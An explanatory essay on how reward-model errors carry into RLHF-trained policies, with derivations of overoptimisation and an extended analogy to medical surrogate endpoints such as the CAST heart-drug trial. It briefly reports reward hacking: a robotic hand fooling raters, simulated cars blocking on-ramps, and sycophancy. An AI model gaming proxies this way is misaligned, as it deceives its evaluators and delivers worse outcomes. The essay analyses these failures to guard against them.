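# How reward model errors carry into the trained policy, and when a learned reward can stand in for human judgement

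## How a learned reward stands in for human judgement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly people would rate an AI system's output. Developers use these predictions to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, when no formula can measure the quality they want, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. People can recognise these qualities, but their time is expensive, and a training run needs scores for more outputs than anyone could pay people to read. Developers therefore buy a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them and use its scores for training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of judgements that cost too much to buy at scale: a physician's review of a drafted clinical note and a lawyer's verification of a legal brief. Instead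 of fitting a reward model, developers can also prompt an existing language model to grade outputs as an "LLM judge".

A learned reward is a surrogate for human judgement that is easier to obtain, much as surrogate endpoints in drug trials replace outcomes that are harder to measure. The learned reward scores some outputs wrongly, and training carries some of those errors into the policy's behaviour. A short derivation from the way developers train on a learned reward shows which errors carry over and how strongly.

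### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, still presents the three stages of that work as the typical pipeline.

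OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers, teaching it to imitate them. The resulting model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. It serves as the reference policy because later training starts from it and developers measure drift against it.

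In the second stage the contractors compared responses, which is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, with two responses to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater chose that answer. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters rank between four and nine responses at a time, for about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any method that turns their choices into scores has to allow for some randomness in those choices.

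The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this by supposing that every response has a hidden score r and that only the gap between two scores affects the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The reward gap between responses A and B is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives A a 95% chance.

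To learn the scores, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down. The push is strong when the current scores rank the pair in the wrong order and weak when the chosen response is already far ahead. The data don't determine where zero falls on the scale, because adding five to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

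The third stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy produced a response, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted probability towards responses that scored well.

### Training on the score

If developers maximised the learned reward alone, the policy could exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. They therefore subtract a penalty for drift, the KL divergence from the reference policy. Write p for the policy in training and p₀ for the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the responses y that p produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when p often gives responses that p₀ would almost never give. For each prompt, training then maximises

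E_p[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀)

where E_p is the average over p's responses and β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes drift cheaper and pushes the policy harder towards high scores. Papers differ on this symbol. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β as above, while Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the penalty by β, so theirs is the reciprocal.

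The best policy has a closed form. Multiply the objective by β and put both terms under one average:

E_p[ log( p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / p(y) ) ]

The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum over all responses Z, and let p_β(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z. The expression then becomes

log Z − KL(p ‖ p_β)

Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at p = p_β. This p_β is the reference probability times exp(β × reward), rescaled to sum to 1.

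Real training only approximates this formula. Shapira and colleagues expect the usual algorithm, PPO, to come close when it runs near convergence on a flexible enough model, and Dandapanthula and colleagues call the formula a simplifying assumption. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for r, which let them train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Their method still has a learned reward, implicit in the ratio of trained to reference probabilities.

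### Which errors reach the policy

Let h(y) be the true reward, the score that human judgement would give on the same scale. The reward error is the learned reward minus the true one, e(y) = r(y) − h(y), and it is positive for an overrated response. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, Z drops out of the ratio of their probabilities:

p_β(A) / p_β(B) = [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] × exp(β[h(A) − h(B)]) × exp(β[e(A) − e(B)])

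Training on the true reward would have produced the first two factors. All the distortion is in the last factor, which depends only on the difference between the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, that difference is zero and the error doesn't change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

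Errors that differ between responses do not cancel. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one by 1, the trained policy favours that one at odds of exp(β) to 1. At β = 2 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a split of 88% to 12%. At β = 4 they are about 55 to 1, a split of 98% to 2%.

In that case, the answers become less varied but no worse. If the overrated response's true reward is instead 0.5 lower than the other's, but the learned reward still scores it 0.5 higher, the policy at β = 4 produces it 88% of the time. Training on the true reward would have reduced that to 12%.

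Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that reward models learn what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. They cite an experiment in which raters judged a robotic hand from flat images. Training taught the hand to move between the raters' viewpoint and an object instead of reaching for it, because the raters could not tell the difference. A reward model can predict this approval perfectly and still have a large error if the true reward is successful grasping.

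### Why a good correlation may not last

Now let β rise gradually. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is the average learned reward under the current policy, E_β[r], so differentiating the logarithm of the optimum gives

d/dβ log p_β(y) = r(y) − E_β[r]

A response gains probability while its score is above the current average and loses it otherwise. The average true reward is the sum of h(y) p_β(y) over all responses, and its rate of change is therefore

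d/dβ E_β[h] = E_β[h r] − E_β[h] E_β[r] = Cov_β(h, r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of true and learned reward under the current policy. Shapira and colleagues, who study sycophancy (a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs), prove the identity for any bounded property of a response. Replacing h with r turns the right-hand side into the variance of the learned reward, which cannot be negative. The expected learned reward therefore never falls as β rises, even if the expected true reward does.

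Before training, developers can only measure the covariance on responses from the policy they have. Training then changes which responses are common. Imagine a prompt with three kinds of response. Mediocre ones have a true and a learned reward of 0, and good ones have 1 on both. A rare bad kind is worth −1, but the reward model scores it 3. The formula for the optimum gives these results:

| β | Mediocre | Good | Bad | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
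|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 26.6% | 72.3% | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 53.8% | 43.5% | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 85.4% | 2.71 | −0.71 |

The correlation between the two rewards is 0.97 under the reference policy and −0.99 at β = 4. A check on 300 reference responses would probably include no bad ones, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for the stage at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls, and experiments with real reward models have traced its curve.

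Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that correlations broke down in this way in five environments, including language-model training. Another was a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim was to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with lower commuting time. The policy trained only on speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. True reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000.

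### Where the surrogate enters, and how to measure the harm

In all these cases, training maximised only the learned reward, apart from any penalty for drift. The learned reward can also be one weighted term among several. Ouyang and colleagues trained the main InstructGPT models with a further term for predicting ordinary text, to stop them losing skill on standard language tasks. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of an agreement score from the learned reward, to keep training from increasing sycophancy. If a learned reward has weight w in a sum of rewards, its errors multiply the odds of A over B by exp(βw[e(A) − e(B)]), so lowering w reduces their effect just as lowering β would. The added terms can also have errors, and Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement is noisy and open to exploitation.

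A learned preference model may also serve as a plug-in estimate inside another objective. Liu and colleagues describe a "doubly robust" method that combines a preference model with a model of the reference policy. Its estimate converges on the right answer if either model is correct. The policy's shortfall depends on the product of the two models' errors, so an error of 0.1 in each contributes on the order of 0.01.

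Reward-model scores can also decide which model to keep or release. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised model by its reward-model score, although human ratings remained their main test of the finished systems. When two candidates answer the same prompts, an error that is the same for every response cancels out of the comparison, as it does in training. But if candidates are judged against a fixed pass mark, overrating every response equally will let some models pass that should fail.

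The usual measure of harm from training on a surrogate is regret, the true value lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Dandapanthula and colleagues value a policy by its average true reward minus the drift penalty. They define regret as the value of p_h, the optimal policy for the true reward, minus the value of p_r, the optimal policy for the learned reward, which works out to KL(p_r ‖ p_h)/β. In the three-response example at β = 4, the regret is 2.9, of which 1.7 is lost true reward and the rest is a larger penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

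A reward model can have a low error on its own data and still lead to large regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, attribute this mainly to the change in the distribution of responses during training. Coverage describes how well the labelled data represent the responses that the trained policy will produce. To measure it, Dandapanthula and colleagues divide a response's probability under a policy by its probability in the distribution that supplies the labels. The "coverage factor" is the largest such ratio over all responses and a range of policies from p_r to p_h, so a high value means poor coverage. If people label only outputs of the reference policy, the factor in the example is about 854, because the bad responses make up 85.4% of what the trained policy produces and 0.1% of what the raters see.

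Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that regret is at most the product of β/2, the coverage factor, and the variance of the reward error over the labelling distribution. An error shared by all responses doesn't affect the variance, just as it cancels in the odds. In the example, the variance is only 0.016, but the regret is still 2.9.

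## The heart drug trial that showed how a surrogate can mislead

Medical researchers have also found that a surrogate can look reliable and still mislead. In the 1980s they used the number of irregular heartbeats a patient had after a heart attack as a surrogate for survival. Doctors had good reasons to trust this surrogate, and they had drugs that lowered it. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether those drugs also kept patients alive.

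The irregular beats were ventricular extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has had time to fill. The report on the trial, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991), noted that these beats are a risk factor for death after a heart attack and that doctors often treated them with drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical article that retells the case, explains that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that stops the heart from pumping. It was therefore plausible that a drug that removed the extra beats would prevent some of these deaths.

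The direct evidence of a survival benefit was weaker. According to Wiki Journal Club, the studies that looked for one in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to be conclusive. There were also warning signs about flecainide, which US regulators approved in 1985 for a dangerous fast heart rhythm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

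The trial enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. According to the registry text in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients first received open treatment to identify those who responded to a drug. Only the responders were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the drug groups had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate, so the trial could test whether better survival would follow.

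The organisers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after a mean follow-up of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other heart problems killed 17 and 5. Echt and colleagues could not identify the mechanism behind the extra deaths. Researchers later tested the third drug, moricizine, in a separate trial and stopped that early too. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who did not take it.

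The result applies to a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have applied the result too broadly, to forms of heart disease that the trial didn't study.

### Prentice's conditions

In the month that the two drugs were stopped, the biostatistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the outcome. Write X for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out four conditions for checking this:

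1. P(S | X) ≠ P(S): treatment affects the surrogate.
2. P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y): treatment affects the outcome.
3. P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y): the surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. P(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S): once the surrogate is known, treatment adds no information about the outcome.

The fourth condition carries most of the weight, and it defines unit-level surrogacy: within one trial, the outcome depends on treatment only through the surrogate. To see why it matters, split the outcome by the value of the surrogate:

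P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(Y | S = s, X) P(S = s | X)

Under the fourth condition X drops out of the first factor, so treatment can change the outcome only by changing how often each value of the surrogate occurs. The deaths in the arrhythmia trial don't fit this. If the drugs had affected survival only by reducing extra beats, and patients with fewer extra beats had been less likely to die, the drug groups would have had fewer deaths.

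The condition is hard to meet even in theory. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers it left out carried almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women faced the same risk after such a diagnosis. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

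It is even harder to establish from data. Researchers have to show that no treatment effect remains after they account for the surrogate, and a small trial may miss an effect that does remain. The second condition raises a different problem, because people most want a surrogate when no trial has yet shown an effect on the outcome.

A surrogate that passes is also valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and pointed to a large prevention trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

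### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

Few surrogates could be expected to capture an entire treatment effect, so Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, suggested measuring how much of it they capture. Let b be the effect of treatment on the outcome, and b′ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

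PE = 1 − b′/b

A value of 1 means that nothing remains after the adjustment, as the fourth condition requires.

The example was a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 men. Over about seven years, 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the drug group had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The drug changed the log-odds of these events by an estimated −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol after one year halved this to −0.131. Cholesterol thus explained an estimated 50% of the effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%.

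That interval is too wide to be useful, because b was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues concluded that reasonable precision needs an effect of at least four standard errors. Even then, with favourable assumptions and a surrogate that explains the whole effect, a study would have a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half of the effect, and only a 25% chance of showing that it explains more than three quarters.

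They also saw that noise in the surrogate biases the estimate of how much of the treatment effect it explains. A person's cholesterol varies from one measurement to the next, so adjusting for a single reading removes too little of the effect, and even a perfect surrogate would seem to explain only part of it.

The proportion explained can be below 0 or above 1, despite its name. Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two ovarian cancer trials, using the time until the disease progressed as the surrogate for survival. Adjusting for the surrogate changed the treatment effect from 0.149 to −0.051, which gives a proportion of 1.34. In the arrhythmia trial, the proportion would be negative if patients with fewer extra beats still had a lower risk of death, because adjusting for the reduction in extra beats would make the drugs' harm look larger.

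### Many trials instead of one

Buyse and colleagues moved the question from one trial to many. In each trial i, let aᵢ be the effect of treatment on the surrogate and bᵢ the effect on the outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across trials, the first effect predicts the second. In the simplest version its strength is the squared correlation

R²_trial = Cov(a, b)² / [Var(a) Var(b)]

and the predicted effect on the outcome in a new trial with surrogate effect a₀ is

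b̂₀ = b̄ + [Cov(a, b) / Var(a)] (a₀ − ā)

where ā and b̄ are the averages over past trials. A perfect R²_trial of 1 would leave no unexplained variation around this line.

They paired this with an individual-level R², the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients after adjustment for treatment and trial. It measures how well the surrogate predicts a patient's outcome. It can be high even if the treatment has effects that bypass the surrogate, so it differs from unit-level surrogacy in Prentice's sense.

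A surrogate can hold at one level and fail completely at the other. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reviews one such case, drugs given before breast cancer surgery. The surrogate is pathological complete response, meaning that pathologists find no remaining invasive cancer in the tissue removed. The table lists it with three other surrogates.

| Condition | Surrogate | Outcome | Association among patients | Trial-level R² |
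|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time to progression | Survival | R² = 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Age-related loss of vision | Change in vision at 6 months | Change in vision at 1 year | R² = 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | Complete response | Survival without a further cancer event | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 0.03 |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Survival | Correlation 0.90 | 0.85 |

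Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later cancer events or death of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, how much a treatment raised the complete response rate was almost no help in predicting its effect on that outcome. A developer who reports only that a reward model agrees with human raters on individual responses has the kind of evidence in the fourth column but not the fifth.

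US regulators accept complete response as a basis for accelerated approval of a drug, but require evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this compromise ambiguous as a matter of surrogacy, though clinically tenable.

The approach needs data from many trials. The ovarian cancer study had only four, so the statisticians treated individual hospitals in the two larger trials as separate trials. A high R² may also not hold up in later analyses. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time that patients lived without progression had a trial-level R² of 0.98 for survival across ten older trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. The 2022 review suggests that more effective treatments had become available to patients whose disease progressed, which weakened the link between progression and death. A drug that works in a new way can also break the link.

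R² also leaves open how large an improvement in the surrogate has to be before anyone should believe that the outcome will improve. For example, in one of the smaller ovarian trials, with 274 patients, the effect on log time to progression was 0.25, from which Buyse and colleagues predicted an effect of 0.17 on log survival time. The prediction was close to the observed 0.14, but its standard error was 0.13, so it could not rule out zero effect despite the trial-level R² of 0.94.

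Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, therefore defined a threshold: the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. It is the value of a₀ at which the lower end of the prediction interval reaches zero:

b̂₀ − 1.96 × SE(b̂₀) = 0

Suppose past trials give the line b̂₀ = 0.7a₀, with a prediction error of 0.1. The threshold is then 1.96 × 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.28. If a treatment improves the surrogate by 0.2, its predicted effect on the outcome is positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

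The threshold is easier to use than R² because it is in the units of the surrogate. If it is larger than any effect that real treatments achieve, the surrogate is of little use however well it correlates. The threshold is valid only if the new trial comes from the same population of trials as the old ones, so the interval may be much too narrow for a drug with a new mechanism.

### The surrogate paradox

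Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the worst case the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that several formal definitions of a surrogate, including the statistical one, do not rule out the paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites the heart drugs as a notable example. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that the paradox must arise in at least one of three ways.

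One way a surrogate can mislead is that the treatment also affects the outcome directly, without acting through the surrogate. A drug may help a little by removing extra beats but do more harm by making the heart more likely to fail in some other way. This is the most natural reading of the arrhythmia trial. The two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal heart attacks and rhythm disturbances, but many more patients on the drugs died. That would fit the drugs making such events more lethal, an effect that counting extra beats would not detect.

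A surrogate can also mislead through confounding, in which something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. A badly damaged heart may produce many extra beats and also be likely to stop. The beats would then predict death even if suppressing them did nothing to repair the damage. Simple confounding like this would make a drug useless but not deadly. For the drug to do harm this way, suppressing the beats would itself have to be bad for the heart. Earlier data could hide that danger because healthy hearts have few extra beats anyway.

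The remaining route is that the treatment improves the surrogate for some individuals and worsens it for others, for whom the surrogate matters more. An example with a reward model makes this concrete. Suppose that human approval depends only on the score, and that people approve of 60% of responses with a score of 3, 80% of those with a score of 5 and 85% of those with a score of 9. The old policy scores 5 on every prompt. The new one does better on some prompts and worse on others:

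| Prompts | Old score | New score | Old approval | New approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 9 | 80% | 85% |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.4 | 80% | 70% |

The average score rises by 0.4 and approval falls by ten percentage points, with no direct effect and no confounding. A higher score always means a higher chance of approval, and Prentice's fourth condition holds exactly, because two responses with the same score have the same chance of approval whichever policy wrote them. The average score can rise while approval falls because increases near the top of the scale add little to the chance of approval. Converting each score to its approval rate before averaging would have shown the fall from 80% to 70%.

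Prentice's condition describes a population, and it can hold even when the individual version of the surrogate paradox occurs. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs such a case with a yes-or-no surrogate and outcome. Statisticians have looked for stronger safeguards, such as the conditions proposed in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), which researchers can test on observed data.

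### From drugs to policies

In training, a change of policy corresponds to the treatment, the learned reward to the surrogate, and human judgement to the outcome. Prompts correspond to patients, and the optimisation strength β works like a dose. A trial is a comparison of two policies on the same prompts, with both reward scores and human judgements. Developers have an advantage over doctors because they can give the same prompt to both policies, whereas no patient can both take a drug and not take it.

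Prentice's fourth condition then requires that responses with the same score be equally good on average, whichever policy produced them. For a single prompt, the ideal form of training described earlier satisfies this exactly, because it multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor. The mix of responses at each score therefore stays the same as in the reference policy.

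Let m(s) be the average true reward of the reference policy's responses with score s. Because the mix at each score doesn't change, the trained policy's average true reward is

E_β[h] = Σ_s m(s) P_β(r = s)

and the covariance that governs its rate of change becomes Cov_β(m(r), r). If m never falls as the score rises, this covariance cannot be negative, and stronger optimisation cannot lower the true reward. Under ideal training on one prompt, then, overoptimisation requires m to turn downwards somewhere.

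It did so in the earlier three-response example, where the responses with the highest score were the worst. The score determined the true reward completely, so Prentice's condition held at every β, yet training still led the policy to the worst responses. The developers didn't know m at the highest score, which the reference policy's responses almost never reached. A drug trial has less of this problem if doctors have already seen the treated patients' surrogate values in many untreated patients.

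Real training can also violate the condition. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that raises scores on one kind of prompt may alter responses to another in ways that the reward model's scores don't reflect. Policies built from different base models can also differ in ways that the scores don't reflect. If one policy makes more factual errors that the reward model misses, its responses will be worse than the other's at the same score. This is the direct effect that bypasses the surrogate. An auditor looks for it with a mean residual test, which checks whether human labels differ on average from those predicted from a judge's scores.

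A developer can also use the trial-level approach by measuring how much each of many past policy changes moved the learned reward and human judgement, then calculating R²_trial and a threshold effect. Spotify has done much the same to find out when evaluations can replace experiments on users. Successive versions from one training run make poor trials, though, because they share most of their history and probably most of their errors.

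The analogy with drug trials is limited because training a policy involves a much harder search for high scores. A drug's chemistry is fixed before the trial starts, so it does not adjust to the count of extra beats. Medicine does select on surrogates to some extent, since companies pick compounds that improve them and the arrhythmia trial admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. But training selects on the surrogate at every update, from an enormous range of possible responses. It can find responses that no earlier policy produced, much as the simulated cars raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps. A trial-level R² from lightly optimised policies is therefore weak evidence about a heavily optimised one. Even without such a search, the colorectal cancer figure fell from 0.98 to 0.46.

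The two cases also differ in causal structure. Extra beats happen inside the patient and could plausibly cause death, so it made sense to think that removing them would help. A reward score can't affect the quality of the response it rates, because the reward model computes it after the response is written. The score and human judgement both depend on the text, so in a strict causal sense no effect of training on quality passes through the score. Prentice's condition can still hold, since it concerns only what the score predicts. But a developer can't point to a mechanism through which higher scores make responses better, as cardiologists could with the extra beats, so the case for a reward model has to rest on evidence that its scores and human judgement keep moving together as the policy changes.

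Scores do have a causal role during training, because they determine the next version of the policy. The closest medical parallel is a doctor who changes a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues, in the 2022 review, regard such changes as arguably the most important reason why a surrogate that works among patients can fail across trials. For example, if surgeons find cancer remaining after the first round of drugs, doctors may prescribe a more aggressive second round, and patients who started on the weaker drug may then live just as long as those who started on the stronger one. Doctors who change treatment this way are usually trying to improve the outcome itself, whereas a training algorithm responds only to the score and the drift penalty.

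Finally, survival is a more reliable outcome than human judgement, because doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, but raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. Raters can also agree and be wrong, as they were about the robotic hand, and none of the tests described here can detect an error that all the raters share.

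## What rater error does to a reward model

A reward model learns from people who misread answers, get tired and guess when two responses seem equally good. They may also share a preference for a style that has little to do with quality. Errors-in-variables theory, a branch of statistics, describes how such mistakes affect a fitted model. Researchers often use it in fields like nutrition, where much of the data is self-reported. The harm depends on what causes the mistakes as well as how many there are.

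### Kinds of measurement error

Write X for a true quantity and X* for a measurement of it. Classical error, as the US National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error* defines it, has the form

X* = X + e

where e averages zero and is independent of X. A rater who scores answers out of ten, and is a point too generous as often as a point too harsh, makes this kind of error.

Berkson error reverses the roles:

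X = X* + e

Here the error e averages zero and is independent of the measurement. This kind of error arises when researchers record a group's average chemical exposure for every worker in the group, or when the measurement is a prediction from a regression. A well-fitted reward model's scores are predictions with this kind of error. Among responses like those it was trained on, the ones it scores 5 have an average true reward of 5, though the true rewards of individual responses lie above or below that.

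Whether an error is differential depends on what researchers are comparing. If richer and poorer people misreport their health in the same way, comparing them is still fair, but if one group misreports more, the comparison is biased. A comparison of two policies is biased in the same way when raters overrate confident answers and one policy sounds more confident.

### How noise flattens a relationship

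Suppose that a researcher wants the slope b of an outcome Y on X but has only X*, measured with classical error. The fitted slope is the covariance of Y and X* divided by the variance of X*. Because e is unrelated to X and Y, it adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance:

Cov(Y, X*) / Var(X*) = Cov(Y, X) / [Var(X) + Var(e)] = λb

where λ = Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(e)]

This λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the true quantity. Statisticians call the flattening attenuation. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2026) gives typical sizes for it. Noise with a tenth of the spread of the true values lowers the slope by 1%, noise with a third of the spread by 10%, and noise with the same spread by half. Ting also trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on noisy inputs,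 and its predictions were flattened as much as those of a straight-line fit. More data would not have helped, and neither did regularisation, which penalises large weights. Berkson error leaves the slope unchanged, because Cov(Y, X*) is then b times Var(X*).

The same ratio determines how much a policy gains from training on a noisy reward. By the covariance identity derived earlier, when β starts to rise, the true reward h grows by Cov(h, r) / Var(r) for every unit that the learned reward r grows. This ratio is λ if r equals h plus a classical error e, and 1 if the error is Berkson. In the classical case, if h and e are normally distributed, the ratio stays the same at every β, so training on a reward with a reliability of 0.6 improves true quality by 60% of the apparent gain.

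Noise in the outcome Y is less harmful, because it makes a linear slope less precise but doesn't bias it. The noise in a reward model's training data is all in the outcome, since the text of each response is recorded exactly and the raters' mistakes affect only the labels. If raters gave numerical scores with classical error, enough labels would average the error away. But a preference label has only two values, so when the right answer is A, the only possible mistake is B, and the error can't be classical.

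### Random mistakes in preference labels

Let p be the probability that a rater without slips would choose response A, and suppose that a random share ε of the recorded choices are the wrong way round. A label then favours A if the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or preferred B and recorded it wrongly:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels learns the log-odds of the new probability instead of the old one. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1. The last column shows what happens if raters are instead half as sensitive to every difference in quality.

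| True reward gap | True chance of choosing A | Chance with 10% flips | Gap learned with 10% flips | Gap learned with half the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. If 10% of labels are flipped, the better answer's chance of winning a comparison can't exceed 90%, however much better it is, so the learned gap can't exceed log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A reward model trained on these labels will learn nearly the same gap between a good answer and a bad one as between a good answer and a disastrous one.

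Flips also make the gaps inconsistent with one another. Take three responses with true rewards of 0, 2 and 4. The labels imply a gap of 1.4 between neighbours, and so 2.8 between the best and the worst, but direct comparisons of those two imply 2.0. A single set of scores can't match all three comparisons. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit has gaps of about 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. A different mix of pairs would give different scores, so the choice of comparisons affects the reward even when the raters' error rate is constant.

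Reduced sensitivity is easier to undo than random flips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as a higher "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every reward difference, so raters who judged a pair correctly 90% of the time now do so 75% of the time. Doubling β then restores exactly the policy that training on the true reward would have produced. After random flips, doubling β would roughly restore a reward gap of 4 but stretch a gap of 2 to 2.8.

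Both kinds of noise keep the responses in the right order if raters record the wrong choice less than half the time. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that the right order is enough for the optimal policy to improve on the reference policy. This fits the earlier result that stronger optimisation can't lower the true reward if responses with higher scores are never worse on average. The theorem guarantees an improvement but not the best possible policy, and it requires the right order for every pair of responses, including pairs no rater has seen.

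Nishimori and colleagues also propose a way to learn the order without knowing ε. Training minimises a loss ℓ(z), where z is the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice. They use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. With random flips the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Flipping labels therefore rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same reward function still has the lowest loss. The standard Bradley-Terry loss lacks this property, and an earlier correction for it requires knowing the flip rate in advance.

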